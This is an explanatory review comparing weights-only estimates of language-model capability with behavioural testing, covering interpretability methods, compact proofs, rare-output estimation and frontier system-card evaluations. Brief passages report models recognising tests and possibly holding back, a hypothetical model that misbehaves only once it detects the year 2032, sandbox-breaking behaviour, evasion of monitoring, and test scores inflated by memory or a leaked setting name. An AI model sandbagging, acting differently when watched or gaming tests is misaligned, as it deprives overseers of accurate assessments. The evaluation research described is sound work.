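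Because ReLU(x) − ReLU(−x) equals x for every number x, these simplify to ReLU(x₁ − x₀) and ReLU(x₀ − x₁). The score for the first position is the first hidden value minus the second, and the score for the second position is the second hidden value minus the first. If the numbers are 3 and 1, the hidden values are 0 and 2, the scores are −2 and 2, and the network correctly picks the second position. The same argument covers every pair of unequal numbers, so we know without testing that the network's accuracy is 100%.

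Training rarely produces such tidy weights, but small networks sometimes come close enough that a program can find the algorithm in them. Michaud, Liao and colleagues (2024) wrote a program that turns trained recurrent networks, which read their input one item at a time, into Python code. It produced working code for 32 of 62 simple tasks. Language models are much harder to analyze, and most work on them has begun with single parts.

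### What an attention head writes

An attention head copies information from earlier tokens to the current one. Elhage, Nanda and colleagues (2021), in *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits*, showed that where a head looks and what it writes are separate calculations. They studied small language models made only of attention layers, and wrote the second calculation as a product of four matrices:

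W_U W_O W_V W_E

From right to left, W_E turns a token into a list of numbers, W_V selects what the head takes from it, W_O adds the result to the model's running total, and W_U turns that total into a score for every possible next token. The product is a table that gives, for every pair of tokens, how much attending to one raises the score of the other. Computing it requires no text or forward pass. With a vocabulary of 50,000 tokens, the table has 2.5 billion entries.

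The largest entries show what the head does, and sometimes what it gets wrong. If a head makes "mind" more likely after "keep … in" and "bay" more likely after "keep … at" by attending to "keep" in both cases, it must also make "keep … in bay" and "keep … at mind" more likely, because its output depends only on the word it attends to. Elhage and colleagues often found mistakes of this kind in the weights.

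They also wanted an automatic test for copying, which means that looking at a token raises that token's own score. Their test uses eigenvalues. An eigenvector of the table is a combination of tokens that the table turns into a multiple of itself, and the eigenvalue is that multiple. If it is positive, the tokens in the combination tend to raise their own scores, and if it is negative, they tend to lower them. The balance can be put into one number:

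copying score = Σλ / Σ|λ|

Eigenvalues of 3, 1 and −1 add up to 3, and their absolute values add up to 5, so the score is 0.6. A head with only positive eigenvalues scores 1. A random matrix has about as many negative eigenvalues as positive ones and scores close to 0. Some eigenvalues may be complex, but these come in pairs whose imaginary parts cancel in the sum. The calculation also takes much less compute than a table of this size would normally require. The table has no more nonzero eigenvalues than the head has internal dimensions, often 64 or 128, and multiplying the four matrices in a different order gives a small matrix with the same nonzero eigenvalues.

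In a one-layer model with 12 heads, Elhage and colleagues concluded from the eigenvalues that 10 heads were copying, which agreed with their reading of the tables. They warn that the test can mislead. For example, the matrix with rows (4, 3) and (−2, −1) has eigenvalues 2 and 1, so it passes the test perfectly, but its second token lowers its own score by 1.

Even a correct result describes only part of a capability. To continue a repeated sequence, the copying heads that Opus found in Kundu's language models must also find the right place to copy from, which the eigenvalue test doesn't cover. Elhage and colleagues call heads that do both induction heads, and found that they develop only in models with at least two attention layers, because the search depends on information that an earlier head has already moved. So 10 of the 12 heads in a one-layer model can pass the copying test even though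 the model has no general ability to continue a repeated sequence. Other heads may also duplicate or cancel what a copying head writes, so an analyst has to account for the rest of the network to get from one head to a success rate.

### Splitting weights into parts

An attention head may not be the right part to study. Bushnaq, Braun and colleagues (2026), in *Interpreting Language Model Parameters*, found that attention layers often spread one computation over several heads, so testing each head separately could miss it. They use parameter decomposition, which searches for a network's parts without assuming that they match its heads or units.

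In *Interpretability in Parameter Space*, Braun, Bushnaq and colleagues (2025) split a network's weights into parts with three requirements. The parts should add up to the original weights, the network should need as few of them as possible for any one input, and each should be as simple as possible. For example, the matrix with rows (2, 0) and (0, 3) is the sum of one part with rows (2, 0) and (0, 0) and another with rows (0, 0) and (0, 3). On the input (1, 0), only the first part affects the output. In a trained network the parts share matrix entries, so a computer has to search for a good split.

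Braun and colleagues tested their method on toy networks. It used gradients to judge a part's importance, but *Stochastic Parameter Decomposition* (2025) argues that gradients are often a poor guide to what a part does. The newer method removes parts by random amounts and checks whether the output changes.

Bushnaq and colleagues made this check stricter. They write each weight matrix as a sum of pieces, each the product of one column and one row. A helper network estimates how important each piece is for the current input, from 0 to 1. The method can then multiply each piece by any factor between its importance and 1, and it searches for the combination of factors that changes the model's output most. Suppose one piece adds 5 to an output and another subtracts 5. Removing both changes nothing, so both would seem unimportant under a lenient check. The stricter check also tries removing only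 one, which shifts the output by 5, so it correctly counts both as in use.

They applied the method to a four-layer language model with 67 million weights, leaving out the tables that convert between tokens and numbers. This is the largest model that any of these three papers decomposed as a whole. The result had about 10,000 active pieces, and the model used an average of 205 of them at each token. Many pieces responded to recognisable kinds of text, such as particular verbs. The researchers could also change how the model predicted emotions by editing pieces by hand.

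The decomposition is still a rough copy of the model. When the researchers kept only the pieces that the helper network marked as important, the error in predicting the next token rose from 2.71 to between 2.94 and 3.02, depending on the cut-off. The original model had reached those levels after 8% to 12% of its training, so the selected pieces miss much of what it learned afterwards. In the stricter check, 20 steps of searching for harmful reductions changed the output moderately, but after 160 steps it no longer resembled the original. Bushnaq and colleagues argue that complete resistance to such a search might not be desirable.

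In practice, parameter decomposition needs more than the weights, because fitting the parts means running the model over a large amount of text. It also produces only a list of parts, so estimating how well the model performs a task takes a further step.

### From an explanation to a proof

In *Compact Proofs of Model Performance via Mechanistic Interpretability*, Gross, Agrawal and colleagues (2024) used an explanation of how a network works to prove a minimum accuracy for it. They trained 151 small transformers, each with about 8,300 weights, to read four whole numbers from 0 to 63 and output the largest. The trained models averaged 99.92% accuracy.

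The single attention head attends mostly to the larger numbers and copies what it attends to into the output. Raising a number by 1 multiplies the attention it gets by about 3.4, so a number 10 higher than another gets over 200,000 times as much. Gross and colleagues read this mechanism from the weights. In the matrix that determines where the head attends, the direction corresponding to the size of the number was about 620 times stronger than the next strongest. Copying is unreliable only for numbers below about 7, and roughly one sequence in 7,000 contains only such numbers.

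Each proof consists of a program that calculates a number from any set of weights for this architecture, and a mathematical argument that this number never exceeds the model's true accuracy. Running the program on a particular model completes the proof, and the proof's length is the amount of calculation this takes. The longest proof runs the model on all 16.8 million possible sequences and so gives the exact accuracy.

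A shorter proof uses the fact that attention takes a weighted average. Suppose the sequence is 12, 50, 7, 31 and the right answer is 50. The final number, 31, also matters because the model answers from that position. If the model still answers 50 when 12 is the only number present besides 50 and 31, and likewise for 7, then it also answers 50 with any mixture of 12 and 7. So the proof only needs to check sequences with at most three different numbers.

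Proofs can be made still shorter by finding the worst case for each part of the model separately and adding the results, instead of going through all combinations of three numbers. The total can be too pessimistic, because the separate worst cases may not be able to occur together. Suppose one part contributes −5 when a certain number is odd and 0 when it is even, and another does the opposite. The true worst case is −5, but adding the separate worst cases gives −10. Gross and colleagues reduce this error by moving the average effect of that number from one part to the other before looking for the worst cases.

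| Proof | Calculations | Guaranteed accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Run every sequence | 140 trillion | 99.92% |
| At most three different numbers | 34 million | 95.3% |
| Separate worst cases, with averaging | 2 million | 70.2% |
| Separate worst cases, without averaging | 2 million | 34.9% |

Proving the 95.3% guarantee takes about 4 million times less calculation than running the model on every sequence. But the proof still involves working out the model's answer case by case, so it is close to a very efficient test. The proofs that rely mainly on analysing the matrices guarantee much less, some less than 0.001%. Anyone who only wants a good estimate would do better to run the model on a random sample. By Miller's formula, 5,000 sequences would usually give the accuracy to within 0.1 points. Unlike the proof, the sample leaves a small chance of a larger error.

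A proof also measures how good an explanation is. Among proofs of the same type, the guarantee was usually higher for models that fitted the simple explanation more closely, though the R² was only 0.41 in the clearest case. *Evaluating Explanations* (2025) recommends compact proofs for judging explanations, because an inaccurate explanation weakens the guarantee and a complicated one lengthens the proof.

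The main obstacle to extending these proofs to larger models is that small errors add up. If an analyst simplifies 100 parts of a network and each simplification causes an error of 1 in a random direction, the total error will usually be about 10. A proof has to allow for 100 unless it can show that the errors don't all point the same way. When Gross and colleagues simplified three matrices separately before multiplying them, the error they had to allow for was orders of magnitude larger than the real one, which made the guarantee worthless. They suspect that in many networks there is no short explanation for why the errors cancel. Their models also had no feed-forward layers, and their guarantees assume that all sequences are equally likely. The method works for other input distributions, but someone has to specify the distribution and define a right answer. This is easy if the task is finding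 the largest of four numbers, but very hard if it is giving good legal advice.

### Estimates that compete with sampling

Gross and colleagues suggest giving up the guarantee and assuming that unexplained errors behave in a typical way. The Alignment Research Center, which funded their project, has made this approach its main line of research. It aims to estimate a network's average output from the weights at least as accurately as random sampling does with the same amount of computing.

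The Alignment Research Center's *Competing with sampling* calls this the matching sampling principle. Let M(x) be a network's output on input x. Running the network on 1/ε² random inputs and averaging gives an expected squared error of ε² Var[M(x)]. The principle says that for every network there is an explanation, at most about as long as the list of weights, that lets an estimator G achieve

(G − E[M(x)])² ≤ ε² Var[M(x)]

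in about the same time. Stated like this, the principle is too easy to satisfy, since the explanation could simply contain the answer. The full version therefore requires the estimator to do well on average over many randomly chosen questions about the network. The explanation doesn't have to make sense to a person.

The estimator must also reason from the network's structure. Suppose the inputs are 20-bit strings, and an estimator expects an average output of 0 but gets 1 on all 100 inputs it tries. Sampling would suggest that the average is 1. Without a structural reason to expect the same elsewhere, the estimator may count only those 100 inputs out of 1,048,576, which gives an average of about 0.0001. The researchers defend this restriction by arguing that if the output really is always 1, there will be a short explanation for it.

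Understanding the mechanism helps most with rare events. If a model causes a disaster only when three independent conditions hold, each with a probability of one in a million, the probability of a disaster is 10⁻¹⁸. Someone who knows the three conditions can estimate this probability from about 3 million samples, while someone who only watches for disasters would need about 10¹⁸.

The average output of the nine-weight network can be calculated without sampling inputs. If its two inputs are independent and normally distributed with mean 0 and variance 1, their sum is normally distributed with mean 0 and variance 2. Standard formulas then give the average after ReLU as 0.564 for unit A and 0.200 for unit B, so the average output is 0.564 − 2 × 0.200, or about 0.165. If each input is instead 0 or 1 with equal probability, the average output is 0.5. The weights are the same in both cases, so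 an average output is only defined for a specified distribution of inputs.

With more layers the calculation is no longer exact, because the values that come out of ReLU don't follow a bell curve. Wu and colleagues track cumulants, a series of statistics whose first two are the mean and variance. Cumulants of third and higher order are zero for a bell curve, so they measure how far the values depart from one. Tracking higher orders takes more computation but gives a more accurate answer in wide networks.

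The Alignment Research Center's *Mechanistic estimation for wide random MLPs* compares its methods with sampling on random networks with 256 units per layer. With two hidden layers, the best methods needed about 1,000 times fewer arithmetic operations than sampling to reach the same squared error. With four, they needed about 10 to 100 times fewer. With eight, the version that tracked the most cumulants did worse than sampling. The paper also reports that sampling often took less running time, because nobody had optimised the new code.

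### Rare outputs

An output that occurs once in a million runs will probably not appear in a test of 10,000. *Low probability estimation* (Hilton, 2025) gives the example of a model that behaves normally until it detects that the year is 2032. Such failures matter because a change in circumstances can make them common. Gabriel Wu and Jacob Hilton compared several mechanistic and non-mechanistic methods for estimating these probabilities on language models with one to four layers. They had to specify the input distribution precisely, because the probability of a rare output depends on how often the inputs that cause it occur.

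Wu and colleagues later tried their cumulant method on the same kind of problem. They changed the last step of their random networks to output whether a value was above 3, which was rare. When an event's probability is far below 1 in 5,695, a set of 5,695 samples will usually contain no cases. With a budget equal to about that many samples, their method estimated probabilities 100 times smaller, or about 1 in 570,000, with a typical error below 30%. It remained more accurate than the alternatives until the probabilities were nearly 10,000 times smaller than 1 in 5,695. This is probably the best evidence that calculating from weights can reveal something that ordinary testing would miss. But the networks were untrained, and the rare event was a single number passing a threshold.

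### Trained networks

The cumulant method works because random weights keep the values in each layer close to a bell curve. Training can make particular high-order cumulants important, and there are far too many high-order cumulants to track them all. The Alignment Research Center hopes to solve this by giving the estimator extra advice about which ones matter, updated after every training step. In 2025, its researchers reported substantial progress on networks with one very wide hidden layer in which only the final weights are trained, but they had not solved even that case.

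This plan requires a record of how training selected the weights as well as the finished weights. Wu and colleagues conjecture that, with this record, a mechanistic method can match any other way of estimating. They acknowledge that the conjecture is bold. If it is true, someone could, for instance, estimate how often one chess program beats another without having them play. Even then, the method might help only the developer who trained the model, because outsiders who download the weights don't usually get the training record. The researchers also have no solution yet for inputs, such as text, that are available only as a collection of examples.

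The networks in AlgZoo show how far the approach has come with trained weights. One has the same ten-weight design as the handmade network and gets about 1 pair in 13,000 wrong. For any pair of numbers, the difference between its two scores is a₀x₀ − a₁x₁, where a₀ and a₁ are positive and depend on which hidden units are active. If they were always equal, the network would never make a mistake. In the cases where errors are possible, they differ by about 1 part in 2,048, and from this the Alignment Research Center calculated an error rate of

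1 / (2π × 2,048), or about 1 in 13,000.

That took a handful of operations, whereas measuring such a small error rate by sampling would take tens of thousands of runs.

Another network, with 32 weights, finds the second-largest of three numbers with 98.5% accuracy. Even for a network this small, checking every combination of active units would have been wasteful, so the researchers used approximate symmetries in the weights to reduce the work. Their estimate was roughly as efficient as sampling.

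The approach fails on a network with 432 weights that finds the second-largest of ten numbers with 95.3% accuracy. The researchers worked out what 5 of its 16 hidden units do. Some of these units store the largest number so far, ignoring one particular position. When the ignored position holds the largest number, the unit stores the second-largest. Using this idea, the researchers built a network by hand that was 99% accurate. But most of the other 11 units have dense connections that nobody has explained, and the errors in the approximate descriptions grow as the units become more complex. The researchers couldn't use what they knew to estimate the trained network's accuracy well, and they say an estimate that matched random sampling would be a major breakthrough. Language models can easily do the same task, so the researchers regard explaining networks of this size as practically a precondition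 for fully explaining a language model.

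## The case for running the model

The 432-weight network's accuracy is easy to measure by running it on 10,000 inputs and counting the right answers, but nobody has explained the network well enough to estimate its accuracy reliably from its weights. People who favour behavioural evaluation think the same is true of models in general. They argue that a test measures the ability itself, whereas a statistic of the weights is only correlated with it. Prompts, tools and thinking time also affect what a model can do, and none of them are in the weights. Building a weights-only predictor also usually requires running many models first, to get the scores it should predict.

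### What a successful test proves

Seeing a model succeed at a task can settle whether it has a capability, even without a theory of how the model works or a population of similar models to compare it with. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026), a report on the model's testing and safeguards, describes a test in which Astra had to find and exploit unknown flaws in a widely used web browser. Security experts supervised the work for safety but could not offer any ideas. After 29 hours, Astra had an exploit that ran code outside the browser's protective sandbox. The experts then found that this copy of the browser lacked some of the protections in the released version, so they asked Astra to adapt the exploit, which took another 12 hours.

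A failure proves much less than a success, because the model might have succeeded with a different prompt or a longer run. OpenAI therefore describes its results as a lower bound on what Astra can do.

Many tests are also less direct than the browser test. For its "High" level of biological risk, OpenAI wants to know whether a model could give novices meaningful help in creating known severe threats. It mainly tests whether the model can troubleshoot laboratory procedures, because it hypothesizes that practical laboratory skill is one of the main obstacles for a novice. The test measures troubleshooting directly, but OpenAI has to infer whether that ability would help a novice make a weapon. It accepts that further studies in real laboratories might change its conclusion. One test for more advanced risks has the model predict how mutations affect SHP2, a human protein that OpenAI says is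 not itself a threat.

Running the model therefore doesn't always measure the capability of interest. But predicting the troubleshooting score from the weights alone would still require the same inference from troubleshooting to weapons, and would add prediction error.

### Tools, attempts and thinking time

In the browser test, Astra worked through OpenAI's Codex software, with web access and up to 64 subagents, which are additional AI agents that handle parts of a task. OpenAI also includes results from Irregular, a security company that tested Astra without access to the public internet. Irregular saw Astra break into browsers, phones and cloud databases, but saw no successful attack on a fully hardened target. The two sets of results would give a reader rather different impressions of the same model, but the targets and time limits may also have differed, so we can't tell how much the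 web access or the subagents mattered.

The number of attempts matters too. If a model has a probability p of solving a task on each independent attempt, its probability of solving it at least once in k attempts is

1 − (1 − p)ᵏ.

A model that succeeds 30% of the time will succeed at least once in four attempts 76% of the time. On one set of ten long cyberattack exercises, Irregular found that Astra solved nine at least once, but its average success rate was 59%. Both numbers are correct, so an analyst with only the weights would have to know which one to predict.

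A supporter of weights-only methods can reply that this is a problem only if nobody specifies the set-up. Once it is specified, as it was for Putterman and colleagues' science questions, the weights determine the expected score. The UK AI Security Institute used an even simpler set-up when it tested Astra on competition maths without letting it write out any reasoning. Astra solved problems 30.9 minutes long half the time, compared with 3.6 minutes for GPT-5.6 Sol, an earlier OpenAI model. The institute warned that Astra might have seen some of the problems in training.

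A behavioural score, like a prediction from weights, applies only to a particular set-up. But if the model is given a new tool, a tester can run the test again. Someone with a weights-only predictor must measure many models with the new tool and refit the predictor, unless they already know how scores with the tool relate to scores without it. Live web access makes prediction harder still, because the result then depends on what is online at the time.

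If capability is defined by a model's internal computation, the set-up doesn't matter. But a developer deciding whether to release Astra needs to know whether it can complete an attack, which takes many abilities working together over hours.

### Predictors that depend on test scores

Most weights-only predictors of accuracy must be fitted to behavioural scores, including those of Unterthiner et al., Putterman et al. and Han et al. Alpha needs no fitting, but the main evidence that it is informative is that it tends to agree with measured accuracy.

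The proofs by Gross and colleagues and the Alignment Research Center's estimate for its ten-weight network show that the dependence on scores can be avoided in principle. But so far they cover only tiny networks doing tasks for which someone can write down a rule for the right answer.

A predictor that needs test scores can still be useful, but it reproduces any errors in those scores. Astra scored 63.33% on 60 questions about practical laboratory knowledge because it refused to answer many of them. When OpenAI counted every refusal as correct, the score rose to 90%, a difference of 16 questions. A predictor fitted to scores that count refusals as wrong would partly learn to predict refusals. Counting them as correct would tend to make it overestimate knowledge.

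### What decides developers' thresholds

OpenAI's Preparedness Framework sets levels of capability at which the company must add safeguards. In September 2026, OpenAI rated Astra "High" for biological and chemical risk based on four tests, along with earlier laboratory studies and outside testing. It used human experts' results to set a threshold for each test.

| Test | Threshold | Astra's score | Score with refusals counted as correct |
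|---|---|---|---|
| Troubleshooting virology experiments | 31% | 55.78% | 63.11% |
| Fixing errors in published laboratory procedures | 54% | 41.36% | 45.37% |
| Practical knowledge and troubleshooting | 80% | 63.33% | 90.00% |
| Fixing errors in unpublished procedures | 36.4% | 48.44% | 63.46% |

Astra passed three of the four thresholds, but only two without the adjustment for refusals. OpenAI describes the "High" rating as a precaution. The next level, "Critical", covers helping an expert create a new and highly dangerous threat, or completing the whole process without a person. Astra fell short on all four of the separate tests OpenAI used for this level. It came closest when predicting how well variants of a virus's outer shell would package, with a rank correlation of 0.528 against a threshold of 0.6. OpenAI set the thresholds for the other three tests partly by surveying 14 outside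 experts, and admits that these thresholds were difficult to choose.

In cybersecurity, a model reaches "Critical" if it can find and exploit unknown flaws in many well-protected systems without human help, or if it can plan and carry out new kinds of attack on such systems from only a general goal. On 7 August, OpenAI announced in *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026) that it could not rule out this level for Astra, based on a few days of internal evaluations and on expert assessments. By September it had decided that Astra met the threshold. The evidence included the browser exploit and a similar attack on an operating system, which took Astra 12 hours. Astra also broke through 10 of 22 defences like those in OpenAI's own systems, while GPT-5.6 Sol broke through one. Irregular reported that Astra solved 86 of 226 challenges based on real software and hardware,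 and GPT-5.6 Sol solved 34.

To assess AI self-improvement, OpenAI tested whether Astra could find 41 bugs that had taken the company's researchers hours or days to fix. Astra scored 78.05%, equivalent to 32 of the 41, which was below the threshold for "High". Other tests covered training small language models and writing fast low-level code.

OpenAI's capability assessment of Astra contains no evidence from the weights alone. OpenAI used probes to identify refusals so that it could adjust the biology scores, but not to estimate what the model could do.

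Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 5.5 gives similar grounds for its decisions. Anthropic treats the model as able to help make known chemical or biological weapons (CB-1) but not new ones (CB-2). In Anthropic's tests, Opus 5.5 differed only modestly from the earlier Mythos 5.1 and still had several of the weaknesses that had kept that model below CB-2. Anthropic also judged that Opus 5.5 could not replace its researchers. Its internal measures didn't show that AI had produced a lasting doubling in the pace of development, and outside testing supported this conclusion. Anthropic's summary of these decisions mentions no estimate from the weights.

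Newer models have led to similar exercises. *Fable and Mythos 5.2*, by the blogger thezvi, quotes Anthropic's account of how experts used Claude Mythos 5.2 on research tasks. In one task, about viruses that infect bacteria, 13 of 16 participants said they could not have finished within the 16 hours allowed without the model. But no team's report scored above 3 out of 10 for feasibility, and Anthropic found that the model overestimated how new its ideas were. Anthropic again decided against CB-2. OpenAI's *GPT-6.2 System Card* (17 November 2026) groups its evaluations by the threshold they inform. Thezvi's *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol* quotes OpenAI's conclusion that GPT-6.2 Astra is its first released model to reach "High" for self-improvement.

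Anthropic uses research into models' internal workings, along with monitoring and outside tests, to judge how Mythos 5.2 will behave in real use, according to Help Net Security's *Claude Mythos 5.2 arrives with stronger bug hunting and less sandbox-breaking behavior* (2026). But this mainly concerns the model's disposition, not its capabilities, and much research of this kind involves running the model.

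Test results alone don't settle these decisions. thezvi complains that Anthropic collects a lot of data and then relies on "vibes", without saying what result would have put Mythos 5.2 over the CB-2 threshold. He also disputes its decision on AI research. METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models, had just estimated that AI was speeding up research at Anthropic by a factor of about 1.9, and possibly as much as 3. That estimate was for a different internal model, but thezvi thinks the two models are close enough that Anthropic's confidence is unjustified. With a weights-only estimate, someone would still have to decide how much capability is too much.

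### Cheaper ways of running a model

A weights-only method that predicts only a benchmark score has to compete with quick ways of estimating that score, not with 41 hours of browser attacks.

The simplest way to reduce the computation needed to test a model is to use fewer questions. MMLU, a broad test of knowledge, has about 14,000 questions, so running a random 100 of them takes about 0.7% as much computation. If the model gets 70% right, Miller's formula gives a margin of error of 9 points either way. That is precise enough to tell a weak model from a strong one, but not to tell two good models apart. Researchers can get a better estimate by choosing questions that represent the rest, although Liu, Lun and colleagues (2026) warn in *Fast and Accurate Probing of In-Training LLMs' Downstream Performances* that small subsets introduce bias.

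Another approach, which Ruan and colleagues introduced in 2024 as observational scaling laws, uses existing benchmark scores from many public models to find how performance on one task relates to performance on others. If a new model already has some of those scores, predicting another takes only a little arithmetic. The prediction's accuracy depends on whether the new model follows the same pattern as the old ones.

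*Forecasting How Good a Language Model Will Be* (Patel, 2026) describes a method that runs the model without having it generate text. The researchers take a worked solution by a human expert or a strong model, pass it through the model under study once, and record how highly that model ranked each token in the solution. They then combine these rankings, giving more weight to tokens that are rare or that come where the model is uncertain.

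Suppose a solution ends with "so x = 7", and every token except "7" is among the model's five most likely choices at its position. A simple count gives the model 3 out of 4. If "so" and "=" have a weight of 1, "x" has 2 and "7" has 4, the score falls to 4 out of 8. The weighted score better reflects that the model predicted the form of the sentence but missed the answer. A model that can't yet solve the whole problem may still do well on some of the important steps, so the method can detect progress before the model gets any answers right.

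Patel and three colleagues fitted a simple formula to these measurements on some tasks and used it to rank models on other reasoning tests. The average rank correlation with the real scores was 0.81, compared with 0.36 when models were ranked by ordinary prediction error. They also used tiny models to choose between 25 sets of training data for a model with a billion weights. The rankings were about as good as those from direct testing and took roughly 10,000 times less compute. When they extended early results to training runs with 18 times more compute, their predictions had about half the error of those based on loss or compute alone. However, a ranking doesn't show whether a model has passed a threshold, and someone has to supply the worked solutions that the method uses.

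Liu and colleagues save time during training by predicting whether a model will answer a question correctly before it writes anything. The model reads the question, and a much smaller network uses the model's internal states to estimate the chance of success. On OLMo3, a 7-billion-weight model, this cut evaluation time from about an hour to about three minutes. Predictions from the best version had an average AUROC of 0.79 over six tests, compared with 0.58 for predictions based on the model's loss. The best version scored 0.92 on HumanEval, a programming test, and 0.67 on MMLU, but the HumanEval result comes from only 64 problems.

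An AUROC of 0.79 means that the method is fairly good at telling which questions the model will get right. It doesn't measure how far the predicted total would be from the real one. The first evaluation also takes a lot of compute, because the small network has to learn from measured success rates. For MMLU, the researchers had the model answer about 10,000 training questions eight times each, or about 80,000 answers in all. The method saves compute later, when researchers reuse the same small network to assess further stages of the training run.

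The method that takes the least compute doesn't run the model under study. In *Look Before You Leap*, Park, Mendes and colleagues (2025) gave GPT-5 a description of a task and how a model would attempt it, with dataset names and all results removed, and asked it to predict the score. On one task, which was to choose the right kind of method for solving an equation, GPT-5 predicted 32% and the real score was 21.7%.

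GPT-5 predicted 1,523 results from papers published in 2025 with an average error of 14.6 points. Guessing the average score every time would have given an average error of 23 points. When GPT-5 was confident, its average error fell to 9.9 points. Most of the other language models tested did little better than guessing the average. A prediction takes one query to GPT-5, plus any searches it makes, and can be made before anyone has written the test questions.

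GPT-5's error of 14.6 points is too large for most decisions, but it sets a useful minimum standard. If a weights-only method can't beat it on the same models and tasks, reading the weights has added nothing to knowing the task. Han and colleagues' average error of 0.32 points isn't comparable, because their adapters were nearly alike, while GPT-5's predictions covered many different tasks and set-ups. Few studies of weights-only methods include a behavioural baseline that takes little compute, apart from Unterthiner and colleagues' comparison with training accuracy.

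### Where tests go wrong

Estimators that take little compute can't replace the most demanding tests, because nobody can judge from a hundred multiple-choice questions whether a model can break into a browser. The browser test ran for 41 hours with 64 subagents, which would come to more than 2,600 agent-hours if all of them worked throughout. Testers also run short of time. The UK AI Security Institute couldn't finish testing how well people can monitor Astra when it works as an agent, so it was less sure whether Astra could evade monitoring in practice.

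As models improve, they can reach the maximum score on a test, which then can't measure further improvement. Astra scored 100% on ExploitBench, a test of turning known software flaws into attacks, even at the lowest reasoning setting that OpenAI tried. OpenAI had already retired two older cybersecurity tests for this reason, and it is considering retiring two of the four biology tests in the table above.

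A high score can also come from memory. In one ExploitBench task, Astra failed to exploit the flaw it was given, then used a different published flaw from memory. OpenAI therefore thinks the perfect score may be inflated. It built another version of the test from flaws published after Astra's training data ended, and Astra still did much better than GPT-5.6 Sol. A weights-only predictor fitted to inflated scores would have the same problem.

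Some tests contain mistakes. In one biology test, the model had to find which of five proteins would bind to a target, without being told how many would. OpenAI discovered that the name of a software setting included "single_true", and some versions of the model during training had inferred from this that only one protein would bind. OpenAI has since retired the test. It also found that some problems in an older research test were impossible to solve under the test conditions.

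Failing to bring out a model's full ability is harder to detect, because the only sign is a low score. OpenAI tries to reduce the problem by testing "helpful-only" versions of its models, which have not learned to refuse dangerous requests. On the SHP2 test, Astra scored 0.40 and a helpful-only model scored 0.35. On a test of which bat viruses can enter which animals' cells, Astra scored 0.42 and the helpful-only model scored 0.45. Refusals probably did not keep Astra below the thresholds on these tests, but a better prompt or further training might still have raised its scores.

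Models increasingly recognise when someone is testing them. Help Net Security reports that Mythos 5.2 and Fable 5.2, a version of the same model with stricter safeguards, said they suspected a test more often than any other recent Claude model. Anthropic says this makes it harder to predict how they will behave in real use. OpenAI also found more signs of this awareness in GPT-6.2 Astra than in GPT-6 Astra, according to thezvi. These findings depend partly on what a model writes down, and a model could recognise a test without mentioning it. Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026) lists as limitations that this awareness may be more common than the company believes and that its models may have stronger hidden capabilities.

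Recognising a test affects measures of disposition most, because a model may behave better when it thinks someone is watching. Recognising a test can't make a model solve a problem beyond its ability, so a working browser exploit is equally good evidence whether or not Astra knew it was being tested. It lowers a capability score only if the model responds by holding back. GPT-6.2 did slightly worse than its predecessor on some of the biology tests, and thezvi worries that it may have recognised them and held back, though he offers no direct evidence.

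## Whether predictions hold for unfamiliar models

Testers can give the same test to any model that runs, even one built in a new way. Predicting from weights requires assuming that patterns found in earlier models also hold for the new one. This is risky because weights carry clear traces of a model's architecture, size and training recipe, all of which are related to how good the model is. A predictor can therefore do well on familiar models by detecting which family each one belongs to, but this gives it no basis for predicting what a model from a new family can do. Opus 5.5's habit of naming famous datasets was a version of the same problem.

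### Two families and one norm

Suppose an analyst uses the norm of a model's weights to predict the accuracy of six models, three from a shallow family and three from a deep one.

| Family | Norms | Accuracies |
|---|---|---|
| Shallow | 1, 2, 3 | 64%, 62%, 60% |
| Deep | 5, 6, 7 | 84%, 82%, 80% |

Within each family, accuracy falls by 2 points for each extra unit of norm, but a straight line fitted to all six models rises by 4 points per unit, with an R² of 0.73. This reversal, known as Simpson's paradox, occurs because the deep models have larger norms and also better accuracy, possibly for reasons unrelated to the norm. Guessing each family's average accuracy, without looking at any weights, gives an R² of 0.97.

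The usual check on a predictor wouldn't reveal the problem. If the analyst sets aside the middle model of each family and fits the line to the other four, the predictions are 64.8% and 79.2%, compared with true values of 62% and 82%, and the R² is 0.92. If the analyst instead sets aside the whole deep family and fits the line to the shallow one, the predictions are 56%, 54% and 52%, each 28 points too low.

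### The contest post-mortem

*NeurIPS 2020 Competition* (Jiang, Foret and colleagues, 2020) describes a contest held by the machine-learning conference NeurIPS. Entrants had to propose complexity measures that accurately predict how well networks generalise, or perform on new data. A complexity measure is a number calculated for a trained network, and a lower value should mean better generalisation.

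Martin and Mahoney (2021), in *Post-mortem on a deep learning contest*, analysed about 150 of the contest's networks, of which 96 classified CIFAR-10 pictures and 54 classified the house numbers in SVHN. They split the networks into ten groups. Networks in the same group had the same number of layers and differed mainly in training settings, such as batch size and dropout. For each group, Martin and Mahoney compared test accuracy with the spectral norm, alpha and weighted alpha, none of which needs any data. The SVHN groups gave these values of Kendall's tau:

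| SVHN group | Spectral norm | Alpha | Weighted alpha |
|---|---|---|---|
| 7 layers | 0.36 | −0.25 | −0.14 |
| 10 layers, one batch size | 0.47 | −0.87 | −0.87 |
| 10 layers, several batch sizes | 0.60 | −0.67 | −0.38 |
| 13 layers | 0.01 | −0.74 | −0.75 |

A negative value means that networks with a smaller statistic were more accurate. Alpha therefore behaved as its supporters expect in all four groups. When Martin and Mahoney pooled the groups, the relationship reversed, as it did for the norm in the invented example, and networks with a larger alpha were more accurate. The spectral norm's relationship with accuracy also reversed, but from positive to negative.

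On CIFAR-10, neither statistic reversed. Networks with a larger spectral norm were more accurate, both within the groups and when all the groups were pooled. Among the pooled SVHN networks, a larger spectral norm went with lower accuracy. An analyst with an unfamiliar network can't tell which pattern applies without measuring the accuracy of similar networks.

Martin and Mahoney conclude that norms reflect large changes, such as the number of layers, while alpha reflects finer ones, such as the batch size. They add that weighted alpha, which combines the two, removes the paradox on SVHN, and that this probably explains its success on public models. The CIFAR-10 results don't fit this explanation well. In five of the six groups, weighted alpha had a tau between −0.06 and 0.10, which is close to no relationship. In the sixth it was 0.70, so networks with higher values did better, contrary to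 the theory.

Plain alpha had the expected sign in all ten groups, with an average tau of −0.41 on CIFAR-10 and −0.63 on SVHN. This is fair evidence that alpha can help compare networks of the same design. Martin and Mahoney also believe that many of the CIFAR-10 networks were overtrained, since test accuracy often fell as training accuracy rose, and the theory works best for good models. But someone who downloads an unfamiliar model doesn't know whether its developer trained it well.

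### Changing one setting at a time

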